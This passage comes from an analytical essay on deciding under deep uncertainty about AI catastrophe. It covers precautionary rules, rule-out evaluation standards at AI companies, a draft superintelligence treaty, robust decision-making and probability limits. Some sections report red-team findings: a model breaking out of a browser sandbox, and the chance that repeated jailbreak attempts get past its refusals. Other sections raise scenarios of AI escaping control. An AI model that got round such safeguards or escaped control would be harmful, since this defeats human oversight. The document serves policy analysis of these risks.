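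The objection defeats any principle that forbids whatever might cause serious harm, but not a rule for ranking options. Suppose that halting leaves a probability q of a pandemic with a loss of 1,000 units, which AI would prevent under either of the other options. Halting is then worth −1000q. The lowest expected value of staging is −4, so under maxmin the government should stage if q could be above 0.004 and halt otherwise. Plain maximin again does badly. It favors proceeding, because every option can now lead to a loss of 1,000 and proceeding brings the largest gain beforehand.

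Sunstein accepts a narrower role for maximin. *Laws of Fear* proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases where regulators can't assign probabilities and the worst case is catastrophic, as long as they also consider the costs. In his 2020 article *Maximin*, he calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but grants that it may make sense under that kind of uncertainty. He thinks the choice is hardest when preventing the worst case would also remove very large gains, including "miracles", which are unlikely but enormous benefits. AI could plausibly bring both catastrophes and miracles, so a government that considers only the catastrophes it can't rule out should explain why it doesn't give similar weight to possible benefits such as cures.

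One answer is that extinction is irreversible, whereas many benefits can come later. Most of the growth that AI might bring can come later, but benefits to people who would die during the delay cannot.

### Steel on proportionality

Steel answers the charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis by requiring proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that the version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also count against it. If regulators halt AI because they can't rule out a catastrophe, they have to check whether they can rule out a catastrophe caused by the halt. If they can't, the evidence threshold is too low to guide them, and they need to raise it until at least one option passes. Efficiency means that regulators should prefer the lowest-cost precaution among those that pass.

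Efficiency can change the answer in the example. Suppose engineers design a heavily safeguarded course that brings 3 units and cuts the probability of catastrophe to a hundredth of p. It is worth 3 − 10p, which is at least 2 for every p in the range. Its upper probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, so it also just meets the limit. Under maxmin, the government would now take this course instead of halting. A precautionary argument for a halt therefore depends on there being no effective precaution that sacrifices less benefit, which is partly an engineering question.

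### Whether the principle needs a minimum probability

Gardiner's last condition, that outcomes be realistic, is open to a further objection. People usually adopt a precautionary principle because they have no reliable probabilities, but they seem to need at least a minimum probability to exclude absurd dangers.

The objection is partly right, because something has to keep far-fetched dangers off the list. If reviewers treat the most pessimistic assessor's model as realistic, a government that follows maxmin halts. If they don't, the upper end of the range falls to 1 in 1,000 and the government proceeds at full speed under all four rules. The change is abrupt because the model is either included or excluded, rather than given a small weight as it would be in a weighted average.

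But reviewers could decide which dangers to include without using probabilities, by requiring a described mechanism and evidence that each step is possible. They can check this without agreeing on whether the danger has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. However, an extremely unlikely danger could pass this test if someone described it in detail, while a likelier danger that nobody has described would fail.

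### The rule-out standard at OpenAI

AI companies have begun to apply a precautionary rule of this kind to dangerous abilities. Under a rule-out standard, a developer treats a model as having an ability unless the upper probability of the ability is below a low threshold, such as 1%. Under the opposite rule-in standard, the developer treats the ability as absent unless its lower probability is above a high threshold, such as 95%. If early tests leave the probability anywhere from 5% to 60%, the developer must act as if the model has the ability under the rule-out standard but not under the rule-in standard.

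The two standards also give developers different reasons to investigate. A company that runs no tests never has to act under a rule-in standard, but under a rule-out standard it has to keep its safeguards in place until it has evidence that they are unnecessary. That evidence is hard to get because, although one success proves that a model can do something, many failures may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time.

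In an early case, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter tier, because it could not rule out that the model gave would-be weapon makers enough help to require them (*System card*, 2025).

In the most prominent recent case, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had "Critical" cyber capabilities. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had classed its earlier models no higher than "High".

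The finding came from a few days of preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, and OpenAI acted on it immediately. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its uses as an agent, including in training. The classification mattered because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires adequate safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

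On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

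Under a rule-in standard, OpenAI could have waited until September to tighten its controls. It tightened them about three and a half weeks earlier because it acted on what it couldn't rule out, and later evidence supported the decision. But one success can't show how often such alarms are false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also gives two reasons for caution, the preliminary evidence on Astra and the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's two-week pause in some frontier training came after that attack, so the pause isn't clear evidence of what a rule-out finding alone can achieve.

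To release the model, OpenAI also had to judge that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker's attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Refusal is only one layer, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account restrictions, and limits the most advanced cyber uses to selected testers. But the announcement gives no probability of severe harm and no threshold below which the risk would count as sufficiently small. OpenAI thus used a cautious standard to decide whether the danger was present, but did not say how much evidence would show that the safeguards were adequate.

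### Anthropic's two biological and chemical thresholds

Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

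Anthropic applies a rule-out standard to CB-1. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, two versions of one model, says that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold. Anthropic "conservatively treated" earlier models as having passed it and did the same with this one. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic regards scores above 0.80 as notable. Treating a model as having passed the threshold requires a response that includes automatic filters on conversations and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic considers the remaining catastrophic risk low but not negligible.

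For CB-2, it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold but admitted some uncertainty. Biology experts rated the model's help at a median of 2 out of 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. Of three chemistry experts, two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0. In another exercise, five biologists, each working with a specialist in using language models, planned a defence against an invented crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of the two teams with plant disease specialists from that of the three without. But reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and made errors that only experts would catch.

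A strict rule-out standard would probably have led Anthropic to treat the model as CB-2, since five teams can't rule out that a model could replace a rare expert. Anthropic classified it as below the threshold but still applied expanded safeguards that restrict some advanced biology research. In effect, it used a rule-out standard for the safeguards and a less demanding one for the classification. Anthropic had done much the same in its June system card for the earlier Mythos 5, where it called the CB-2 decision a much less clear judgement than before and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

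The system card for Mythos 5.1 also shows that Anthropic treats unclear results in different ways. In a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of the model with its safeguards removed scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people and no longer distinguished between strong models. Under a rule-out standard, an inconclusive result in that range would count as crossing the threshold until better tests showed otherwise. However, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

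More recent releases follow the same pattern. In its *System Card* (2026) of 22 September, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. It has also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

Anthropic takes a similar approach to users whose purposes it can't establish. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that the company couldn't always tell weapons research from medical research and chose to block work when in doubt. In one case, a scientist sought help with a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Such research can also contribute to vaccines, so here too caution hinders researchers with legitimate aims.

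### When companies set the standard

A precaution works only if the company carries out the response it calls for. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report that its filters against bioweapons work had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Being cautious about the label did not protect those exchanges.

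Companies can also change the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a record of changes to companies' terms, describes how Anthropic reworded CB-2. The threshold used to concern help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now concerns whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped such a team without replacing its specialist might have met the old wording and would not meet the new one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, less than two weeks after the Astra finding, that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

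In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects companies to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed when it is plainly dangerous but technically below the line. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly made good release decisions so far, but he objects that commitments made in advance are meant to bind people when they would rather not keep them. He wants the bar for relaxing thresholds to be much higher, especially when a model is about to cross one, but he would still allow changes because nobody would agree to strict rules that could never be relaxed.

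His argument applies more strongly to states, because a state that relaxes its threshold changes what its treaty partners thought they had agreed to, and they may not have seen the evidence. A company that relaxes its own threshold may still be making a sensible decision about its own model.

### Uncertainty as a ground for prohibition

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* takes precaution much further. It comes from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for stopping the development of superintelligence, and was published on the companion site to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Its first article also bans activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. The stated reason is uncertainty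 about when further progress would produce it.

Under the draft, the harm is extinction, the evidence threshold is that nobody can tell how close the danger is, and the response is prohibition. It would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from a new international agency, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone who exceeded the limits without authorisation would count as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. However, a reported run in the middle range would be approved by default if the agency neither responded nor asked for more time within 30 days.

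In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from MIRI's technical governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set a low training limit for a similar agreement. They reason that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Suppose, in the units used earlier, that raising the limit would bring 4 more units of benefit, but that the dangerous scale might lie between the old limit and the new one. Raising it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below 4 in 1,000. Nobody can show that the chance is that low, so a government that follows maxmin would keep the lower limit.

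This argument supports a limit below the most likely danger point, but it doesn't determine how far below. The treaty draft calls its numerical thresholds guesses. The limit of 10²⁴ is close to current practice, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took four to five times as much computation.

Unlike Gardiner, they also rely on a probability. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and they call even that unacceptable, because nuclear regulators and others act strictly on risks hundreds of times less likely. That comparison wouldn't persuade a reader who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, but such a reader might still accept the argument about where to set the limit if they couldn't rule out 10%.

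Scher and colleagues list what their agreement would give up, including useful AI abilities and the American lead in the technology. They also acknowledge that it could create openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. This partly answers the complaint about forgone benefits. Steel's consistency requirement is harder to satisfy, because the agreement provides for disrupting forbidden projects if necessary. If that led to war between nuclear powers, the precaution would itself have caused a catastrophe. The treaty draft includes a process for settling disputes, intended to minimise unnecessary protective action, but someone would still have to weigh the danger from AI against the danger of war.

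The company cases and the draft treaty therefore use similar reasoning to support very different responses. OpenAI couldn't exclude a dangerous ability in one model, so it tightened controls on that model and released it once it considered the safeguards adequate. The MIRI authors think that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and doubt that this will become much clearer in time, so they would stop everyone from building it, possibly for decades. If safeguards like OpenAI's would work for much more capable systems, the ban fails Steel's efficiency requirement because a less burdensome precaution exists. This objection doesn't apply if those safeguards would not work.

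A fixed computing limit can become less cautious over time. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data make models trained with the same amount of computation more capable every year, so a training run within the limit that is safe today may not be safe later. The treaty draft would let the head of the agency change the thresholds at once if delay posed a security risk, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's executive council approved it.

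## Robust decision-making and plans that adapt

Robust decision-making is a method for finding where a plan would fail before anyone adopts it. For example, a limit on training that becomes less protective as algorithms improve works in one future but fails in another. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures and look for a plan that does reasonably well in most of them, even if another would do better in the future they think most likely.

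### Testing plans against many futures

The method comes from RAND, an American research institute. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, wanted planners to stop asking what the long-term future will bring and to ask which actions today fit their long-term interests. Analysts start by collecting four things: the actions open to the decision-makers, the uncertainties outside their control, the measures by which different parties would judge the outcome, and the possible relationships that connect all of these. A computer then combines them into anything from hundreds to millions of scenarios, each of which pairs one plan with one guess about how the world works. From there the analysts

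1. run every plan through every future and score the results by each party's measures;
2. find the conditions in which the most promising plan does badly;
3. change the plan to deal with those conditions;
4. run the new plan through the futures again, and repeat until no acceptable change helps.

Nobody has to agree on probabilities to begin, and parties who care about different things can each apply their own measure.

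Lempert and his co-authors tried this on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, and found that no fixed policy was robust. They then tested a milestone, under which pollution must stop increasing by a set date, and found futures in which it did badly. The policy they settled on had a "safety valve", which Popper, Lempert and Bankes describe in *Shaping the Future* (2005) as a way to ensure that emissions fall without the cost getting too high. This policy still did badly in some futures, and for those the 2003 study compared its expected regret with that of the best alternative.

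### The break-even probability

Once analysts know where a plan fails, they can work out how probable those conditions would have to be for the plan to be the wrong choice. This is the break-even probability. Suppose a precaution costs k units, removes a share r of the risk, and the catastrophe would cost L units. The precaution is worth taking if the probability p of catastrophe without it satisfies

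p > k / (rL).

The earlier choice was between letting developers proceed at full speed (10 − 1000p), staging (6 − 100p) and halting (0). Compared with proceeding, staging gives up 4 units of benefit and removes 90% of the risk of a 1,000-unit loss, so it is better if p is above 4/900, or about 1 in 225. Two of the three assessors put p below that figure and one puts it above. The hundredfold disagreement between the two lower assessors therefore does not affect the choice.

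The government can ask the same question about how much weight to give the pessimist. If the other two assessors share the remaining weight equally, staging is the best of the three options whenever the pessimist's weight is between about 4% and 60%. Governments that could never agree on an exact weight might all agree that it lies within that range.

Disagreement about values also changes the break-even point. A government that counts the catastrophe as a loss of 1 million units, perhaps because it includes future generations, should prefer staging to proceeding even at the lowest assessor's probability of 1 in 100,000.

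The break-even probability depends on what one government stands to gain, though, so it isn't a probability limit. Staging keeps the average estimate within the limit only if the pessimist's weight is below about 10%. If the weight is between 10% and 60%, staging is the government's best option by its own accounting but still breaks the agreement.

### Nine futures for an AI policy

These break-even figures assume that staging removes 90% of the risk, but nobody knows how much it actually removes. If it removes only half, staging is the best option only when p is between 0.008 and 0.012. If it removes less than 40%, it is not the best option at any p.

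So the government should vary both p and the share of the risk that staging removes. The table combines the three assessors' estimates of p with three values for that share, which makes nine futures. One row covers the three futures with the lowest p, because the share makes almost no difference there. A plan counts as failing in a future if it falls more than 5 units short of the best plan for that future.

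| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Share of risk that staging removes | Proceed | Stage | Halt | Stage with a stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10%, 50% or 90% | 10.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 9.0 | 5.9 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 9.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 9.0 | 5.1 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | −90 | −4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | −90 | −44 | 0 | −4.9 |
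| 1 in 10 | 10% | −90 | −84 | 0 | −10.7 |

Halting fails in six futures and proceeding in three. Staging fails in two, where the risk is high and the tests remove little of it.

The last column shows a revised plan meant to repair that weakness. Developers complete a first stage, which brings 2 of the 6 units and carries a twentieth of the staged course's risk. They then run a test and halt if it gives a warning. The test gives a warning 90% of the time when p is 1 in 10, and 10% of the time otherwise. The revised plan does slightly worse in the safe futures, because of false alarms, and fails in only one future. For the plan to pass there too, the test would have to give a warning about 97% of the time. The government can now investigate whether a test can be that reliable, an engineering question that is more tractable than the probability of catastrophe.

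All these numbers are invented, and real applications to AI policy seem rare. The published cases come mainly from climate, water, flood defence and military planning. For instance, *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) used the method to plan a mix of munitions and found one strategy that held up over a wide range of futures. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress but didn't test competing policies against those two futures.

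The reasons for using robust decision-making on climate also apply to AI. Kunreuther, Heal and colleagues (2012), in *Risk Management and Climate Change*, recommend robust methods because climate studies rarely produce agreement on the range of possible outcomes. These methods are harder to apply to AI, however. Flood planners have models that connect the height of a wall to the area under water, but no accepted model connects a licensing rule to the chance of losing control of an AI system. Analysts could run several rival models side by side, but they would have to build them first.

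### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared robust decision-making with its main alternatives on a problem closer to AI catastrophe. In this problem, a town benefits from letting pollution run into a lake, but above some unknown concentration the lake abruptly turns murky and choked with algae, perhaps permanently.

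In a simple computer simulation, Lempert and Collins represented the uncertainty with a set of alternative probability distributions. They compared the strategy with the highest expected utility, a precautionary strategy and strategies chosen under three definitions of robustness. The first definition is giving up some performance under the best estimate to be less sensitive to assumptions, the second is performing well enough over a wide range of futures, and the third is keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins found robust strategies preferable to the one with the highest expected utility when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options to choose from. They also thought robust methods keep the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its faults.

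The optimal strategy can be fragile. Suppose each unit of pollution brings 1 unit of benefit, ruining the lake does 1,000 units of harm, and the town's best estimate is that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120. The optimal amount of pollution is then 80, the lowest threshold in that range. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 120, polluting up to 80 has a 1 in 3 chance of ruining the lake. Stopping at 60 would have avoided that risk and given up a quarter of the benefit. Much the same reasoning led Scher and colleagues to a low limit on training.

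In the AI example, a government that can only proceed or halt risks falling either 90 or 10 units short, with no compromise available. Robust methods have an advantage only if someone can design a plan between those two options.

A single stylised lake model is limited evidence. Robust strategies look best partly because insensitivity to assumptions counts as a merit in the comparison. A Bayesian who uses precise probabilities and trusts the best estimate would conclude that a robust strategy wastes 20 units.

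### Information-gap theory

Information-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, measures robustness differently. The planner starts with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result v, then asks how wrong the estimate could be before the plan might fall below v. Write U(h) for the set of all values within a distance h of the estimate. A plan's robustness is

the largest h for which (lowest value of the plan anywhere in U(h)) ≥ v.

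In this example, the best estimate of p is 1 in 1,000, and h is the factor by which it might be wrong in either direction. Staging again removes 90% of the risk. If the government insists on a gain of at least 2 units, proceeding guarantees it for h up to 8 and staging for h up to 40, while halting never reaches it. If the government insists on at least 7 units, only proceeding can guarantee the gain, and only for h up to 3. The method thus shows how much protection against error a government gives up by demanding a larger gain.

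The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap decision theory for years. He argues that it is a version of maximin that considers the worst case only within a small region, which makes it thoroughly unsuitable for severe uncertainty. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010), he identifies its measure of robustness with the older "radius of stability", which is how far conditions can shift from a given point before a system fails. The search starts at the best guess and stops at the first failure, so conditions further out have no effect on the result.

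Suppose the best guess is that dangerous AI will arrive in 2035. Plan A works only if it arrives from 2033 to 2037. Plan B works if it arrives in any year from 2027 to 2060 except 2036, when one agency hands over to another. Information-gap theory ranks plan A higher because it still works if the guess is off by two years, while plan B can fail if the guess is off by one. But plan B works in 33 of the 34 years from 2027 to 2060, and plan A works in only 5.

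Ben-Haim and his supporters reply that maximin requires planners to know how bad the worst case is, whereas their theory sets no limit on h and asks only how much error a plan can take. They also point out that a planner who wants a result that is good enough may choose differently from one who wants the best worst case. This is a fair description of how people use the method, and when the best guess is reasonably good, errors close to it do deserve more attention. It doesn't answer the objection about severe uncertainty, which is where Ben-Haim recommends the theory. (Sniedovich's *Review 2-2022* (2022) quotes a 2019 abstract that presents it as a method for "deep uncertainty".)

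For AI catastrophe, the result would depend too heavily on which estimate the analysis starts from. Staging tolerates an error of a factor of 40 from the middle assessor's estimate, but the pessimist's estimate is a hundred times higher than the middle assessor's. If a government started from the pessimist's estimate, staging would fail even with no allowance for error.

### Which futures the analysts include

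Robust decision-making avoids this problem by searching the whole range, but the analysts choose the range. If they leave out the futures in which staging removes only 10% of the risk, the plan with a stop rule never fails in the analysis. A government that wanted that result could call those futures implausible, just as it could question a pessimistic assessor's qualifications.

Counting futures is also misleading. The stop rule works in eight futures out of nine, but that doesn't mean it has an 8 in 9 chance of working. An analyst could add fifty more futures with slow progress and little danger, and proceeding at full speed would then succeed in over 90% of them. Scoring a plan by the number of futures in which it works assumes, without justification, that every future is equally likely.

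It is safer to report the conditions under which a plan fails, here a high risk combined with weak safeguards. Adding futures doesn't change that finding, though leaving some out can hide it. Lempert and his co-authors also tested their safety valve on a range of surprising futures. This is good practice, but analysts can only test surprises that someone has thought of.

A precise Bayesian would point out that the method only postpones the question of probability, because the government still has to judge whether p is above 1 in 225 to choose between staging and proceeding. But that judgement is easier than giving p an exact value, and sometimes all parties will agree on it.

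### The Thames Estuary plan

The stop rule in the AI example is a simple trigger, meaning an observable condition, set in advance, that requires someone to act. Planners call a sequence of measures linked by such triggers an adaptive pathway. The best-known example is the plan to protect London from the sea until 2100.

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has kept storm surges out of London since the early 1980s. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which runs it, began planning for the rest of the century. Its planners didn't know how fast the sea would rise, because the climate models of the time left out some of the ways ice sheets break up. Nor did they know how North Atlantic storms would change. So they began with the defences and worked out how much the water could rise before each one became inadequate. The end-of-century options in *An adaptation pathway in action*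 (2021) include improving the barrier, adding floodwater storage, and building a new barrier, possibly with locks for ships and a second set of gates so that it could close as often as necessary.

A decision has to come well before the water reaches the critical level. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) explains that the date of the decision depends on that level, the predicted rate of change, the time the work takes and an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose a city's sea wall is adequate until the sea has risen 40 centimetres, and replacing it takes 15 years. If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, the wall lasts 50 years and the city can wait 35 before deciding. At 16 millimetres a year, it can wait only 10. At 27 millimetres a year, the wall lasts just under 15 years, so it is already too late to replace it in time.

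The Environment Agency reviews a list of indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. According to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the indicators include the number of people and homes at risk and the condition of the defences, and the agency also follows new sea level projections. The 2021 review found that sea level was rising faster and that the defences were wearing out faster.

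The Environment Agency changed the plan in response to those findings. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. The agency had favoured two of the options for the barrier, but it kept all of them open after a new comparison found that their costs and benefits were now closer. The chosen option has to be working by 2070.

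Three years later the timetable looked doubtful. The agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review on 6 August 2026. The same month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Its gates are closing more often than expected and may reach 50 closures a year by 2035, which is about the most that leaves enough time for maintenance.

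A new barrier could take 30 years to build, in which case a decision in 2040 would produce one in 2070, as originally scheduled. To have one ready by 2060, work would have to begin in 2030, and for 2050 it should have begun in 2020. The monitoring did detect the change, and other measures may allow some extra time. Carbon Brief points out that raising the upriver defences would let the existing barrier close less often and last longer. But even with a slow danger, good instruments and regular reviews, the warning may have come too late to have a new barrier ready by 2050.

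### When the warning comes too late

AI progress is much faster than the rise of the sea, and the danger may not grow in plain view. Suppose systems' scores on some dangerous ability double every D months and governments need R months to respond. To leave enough time, they have to set the trigger no higher than

dangerous level / 2^(R/D).

If scores double every six months and the response takes nine months, the trigger has to be set at about a third of the dangerous level. If the doubling time falls to three months, the trigger has to be at an eighth. If the dangerous level might also be ten times lower than experts think, the trigger has to be at an eightieth of their estimate, which harmless systems would probably reach.

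A catastrophe can also happen before the test that should reveal the danger. In the AI example, 5% of the staged course's risk came in the first stage. If that share were more than about 8%, the stop rule would fail in the worst future even if the test never missed. A city can usually be rebuilt after a mistake with a sea wall, but if an AI system escapes control during the first stage, there might be nobody in a position to act on the test result.

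Governments could use earlier signals, such as the amount of computation a training run will use, which they can know before it begins. This gives them more time to act, but they are again uncertain about how much computation is dangerous. Setting the trigger lower is more cautious but will stop harmless work more often. If the trigger has to be so low that current systems already exceed it, the adaptive plan requires a halt from the first day.

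## What new evidence does to a probability limit

An adaptive plan depends on governments learning as they go, and what they learn can put a programme over the limit without anyone changing it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1% chance that alignment is hard, in which case its AI programme has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the decade. If alignment is easy, the chance is 0.01%. The overall probability is

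0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.06%,

which is inside the limit of 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. Then researchers establish that alignment is hard. The same programme, with the same safeguards, is now at fifty times the limit.

The government made no mistake. Its estimate of 0.06% was the average of what it might believe later, and an average below the limit is compatible with some findings far above it. For a programme that doesn't change, and a government with consistent beliefs,

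P(later estimate reaches B) ≤ present estimate / B.

A government with an estimate of 0.06% could therefore have up to a 60% chance of later being at or over the limit, although in this example the chance is only 1%. If it had kept its estimate at a tenth of the limit, the chance would be at most 10%.

### Before the finding or after it

The parties could apply the limit once, to the probability of catastrophe averaged over everything they might learn, or reapply it after each finding, to their updated probability.

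If a government applies the limit only once, it may carry on after learning that alignment is hard, because the 5% was already part of a permitted average. It could even drop some safeguards and let the risk in that case rise to 9%, since the average would still be just under 0.1%. *How to formulate climate targets under uncertainty and anticipated future learning* (Held and Schreyer, 2020) rejects this approach for climate policy. A government could excuse its actions after bad news by describing how careful it would have been after other news, and nobody could prove it wrong.

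Applying the limit after each finding would require the government to cut the risk from 5% to 0.1%, but it can also give governments a reason not to look for new evidence.

### Blau's dilemma

Chance-constrained programming finds the cheapest plan that keeps the probability of a bad outcome at or below a stated level. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gave an example in which information had negative value under this method, and perfect information was worth even less than partial information. Charnes and Cooper, who introduced the method in 1959, disputed the argument in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975).

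A 1986 analysis confirmed the problem, according to a 2011 letter by Matthias Schmidt, Lorenz and two colleagues, reprinted in Lorenz's *Uncertainty & Learning in Global Climate Analysis* (2011). The letter also shows what the problem means for climate targets. In its example, climate sensitivity (how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles) is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4 °C, and the parties accept up to a 50% chance of crossing a temperature threshold. They have three plans (the costs here are invented).

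| Plan | Stays below the threshold if sensitivity is | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 °C | 1 |
| Middle | 2 or 3 °C | 2 |
| Strict | 2, 3 or 4 °C | 6 |

Without further research, the parties choose the middle plan, which costs 2 and has a 1 in 3 chance of crossing the threshold. If they first learn the true sensitivity, they need the lenient plan at 2 °C, the middle one at 3 °C and the strict one at 4 °C, for an average cost of 3. Parties who care only about meeting the limit cheaply would therefore pay up to 1 unit to avoid learning the sensitivity. Learning it raises the average cost whenever the lenient and strict plans together cost more than twice the middle one, which is the case if the cost of each further cut in emissions rises steeply enough.

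Held and Schreyer reply that the parties get something for the extra cost. The chance of crossing the threshold falls from 1 in 3 to zero, so someone who values lower risk for its own sake need not refuse the information. That is a fair answer to this example, but it doesn't always work. Suppose that after good news about alignment, our government could drop safeguards that cost 1 unit, which would raise the risk from 0.01% to 0.1%. After bad news it would have to halt, at a cost of 200 units. Learning then raises its expected cost by

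0.01 × 200 − 0.99 × 1 ≈ 1 unit.

The average risk also rises, from 0.06% to about 0.1%, because the government drops safeguards in the more likely case. Alignment research would have made things worse on both counts, but only because the government used its whole risk allowance after good news.

The trouble arises because a limit makes the choice between programmes depend on unrelated possibilities. Suppose programme A has a risk of 0.08%, and programme B has a risk of 0.02% but costs more. Both are within the limit, so a government that wants the cheapest permitted programme chooses A. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the government gets the programme it chooses or one whose 0.15% risk it can't change. Choosing A now gives an average risk of 0.115%, which is over the limit, while choosing B gives 0.085%, which is within it. The government therefore switches to B, although the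 coin toss has nothing to do with the merits of A and B.

This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing the same lottery into two options must not change which one a person prefers. Schmidt and colleagues cite a 1988 proof by Peter Wakker that information can leave anyone who violates the axiom worse off, provided they foresee their own later choices and ignore what might have happened but didn't.

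### When no plan can meet the limit

A finding can also make the limit impossible to meet. If even the strict plan failed at a sensitivity of 4 °C, the parties could meet their 50% limit before learning the sensitivity but not after learning that it was 4 °C. Schmidt and colleagues argue that this is the normal case. Nobody can be certain of staying below 2 °C of warming, so sufficiently good research might show that exceeding it is unavoidable.

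Suppose the parties find that alignment is hard and that halting would reduce the risk only to 2%, perhaps because thieves have already copied some of the systems. The parties could then reduce the excess over the limit as far as they can, whatever sacrifice that takes. Held and Schreyer point out that if governments also plan for this finding in advance, they must make any sacrifice today that would reduce the 2% even slightly, however unlikely the finding is.

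They suggest a compromise. Today's decisions have to meet the limit on average, later decisions have to meet it given what governments then know, and governments take their own later behaviour into account now. If alignment turns out to be easy and the risk stays at 0.01%, the average is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.03%,

and today's programme passes. But if good news leads governments to relax until the risk is 0.1%, the average is about 0.12%, and they are back to making every possible sacrifice now. Held and Schreyer find that the compromise avoids this extreme only if some finding would leave the parties strictly below the limit at no further cost. An AI agreement could create that room by not letting a country use up the whole limit after good news.

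### A price in place of a limit

Schmidt and colleagues proposed cost-risk analysis, which puts a price on crossing the threshold instead of forbidding it. The parties choose the plan with the lowest expected value of

cost + β × excess,

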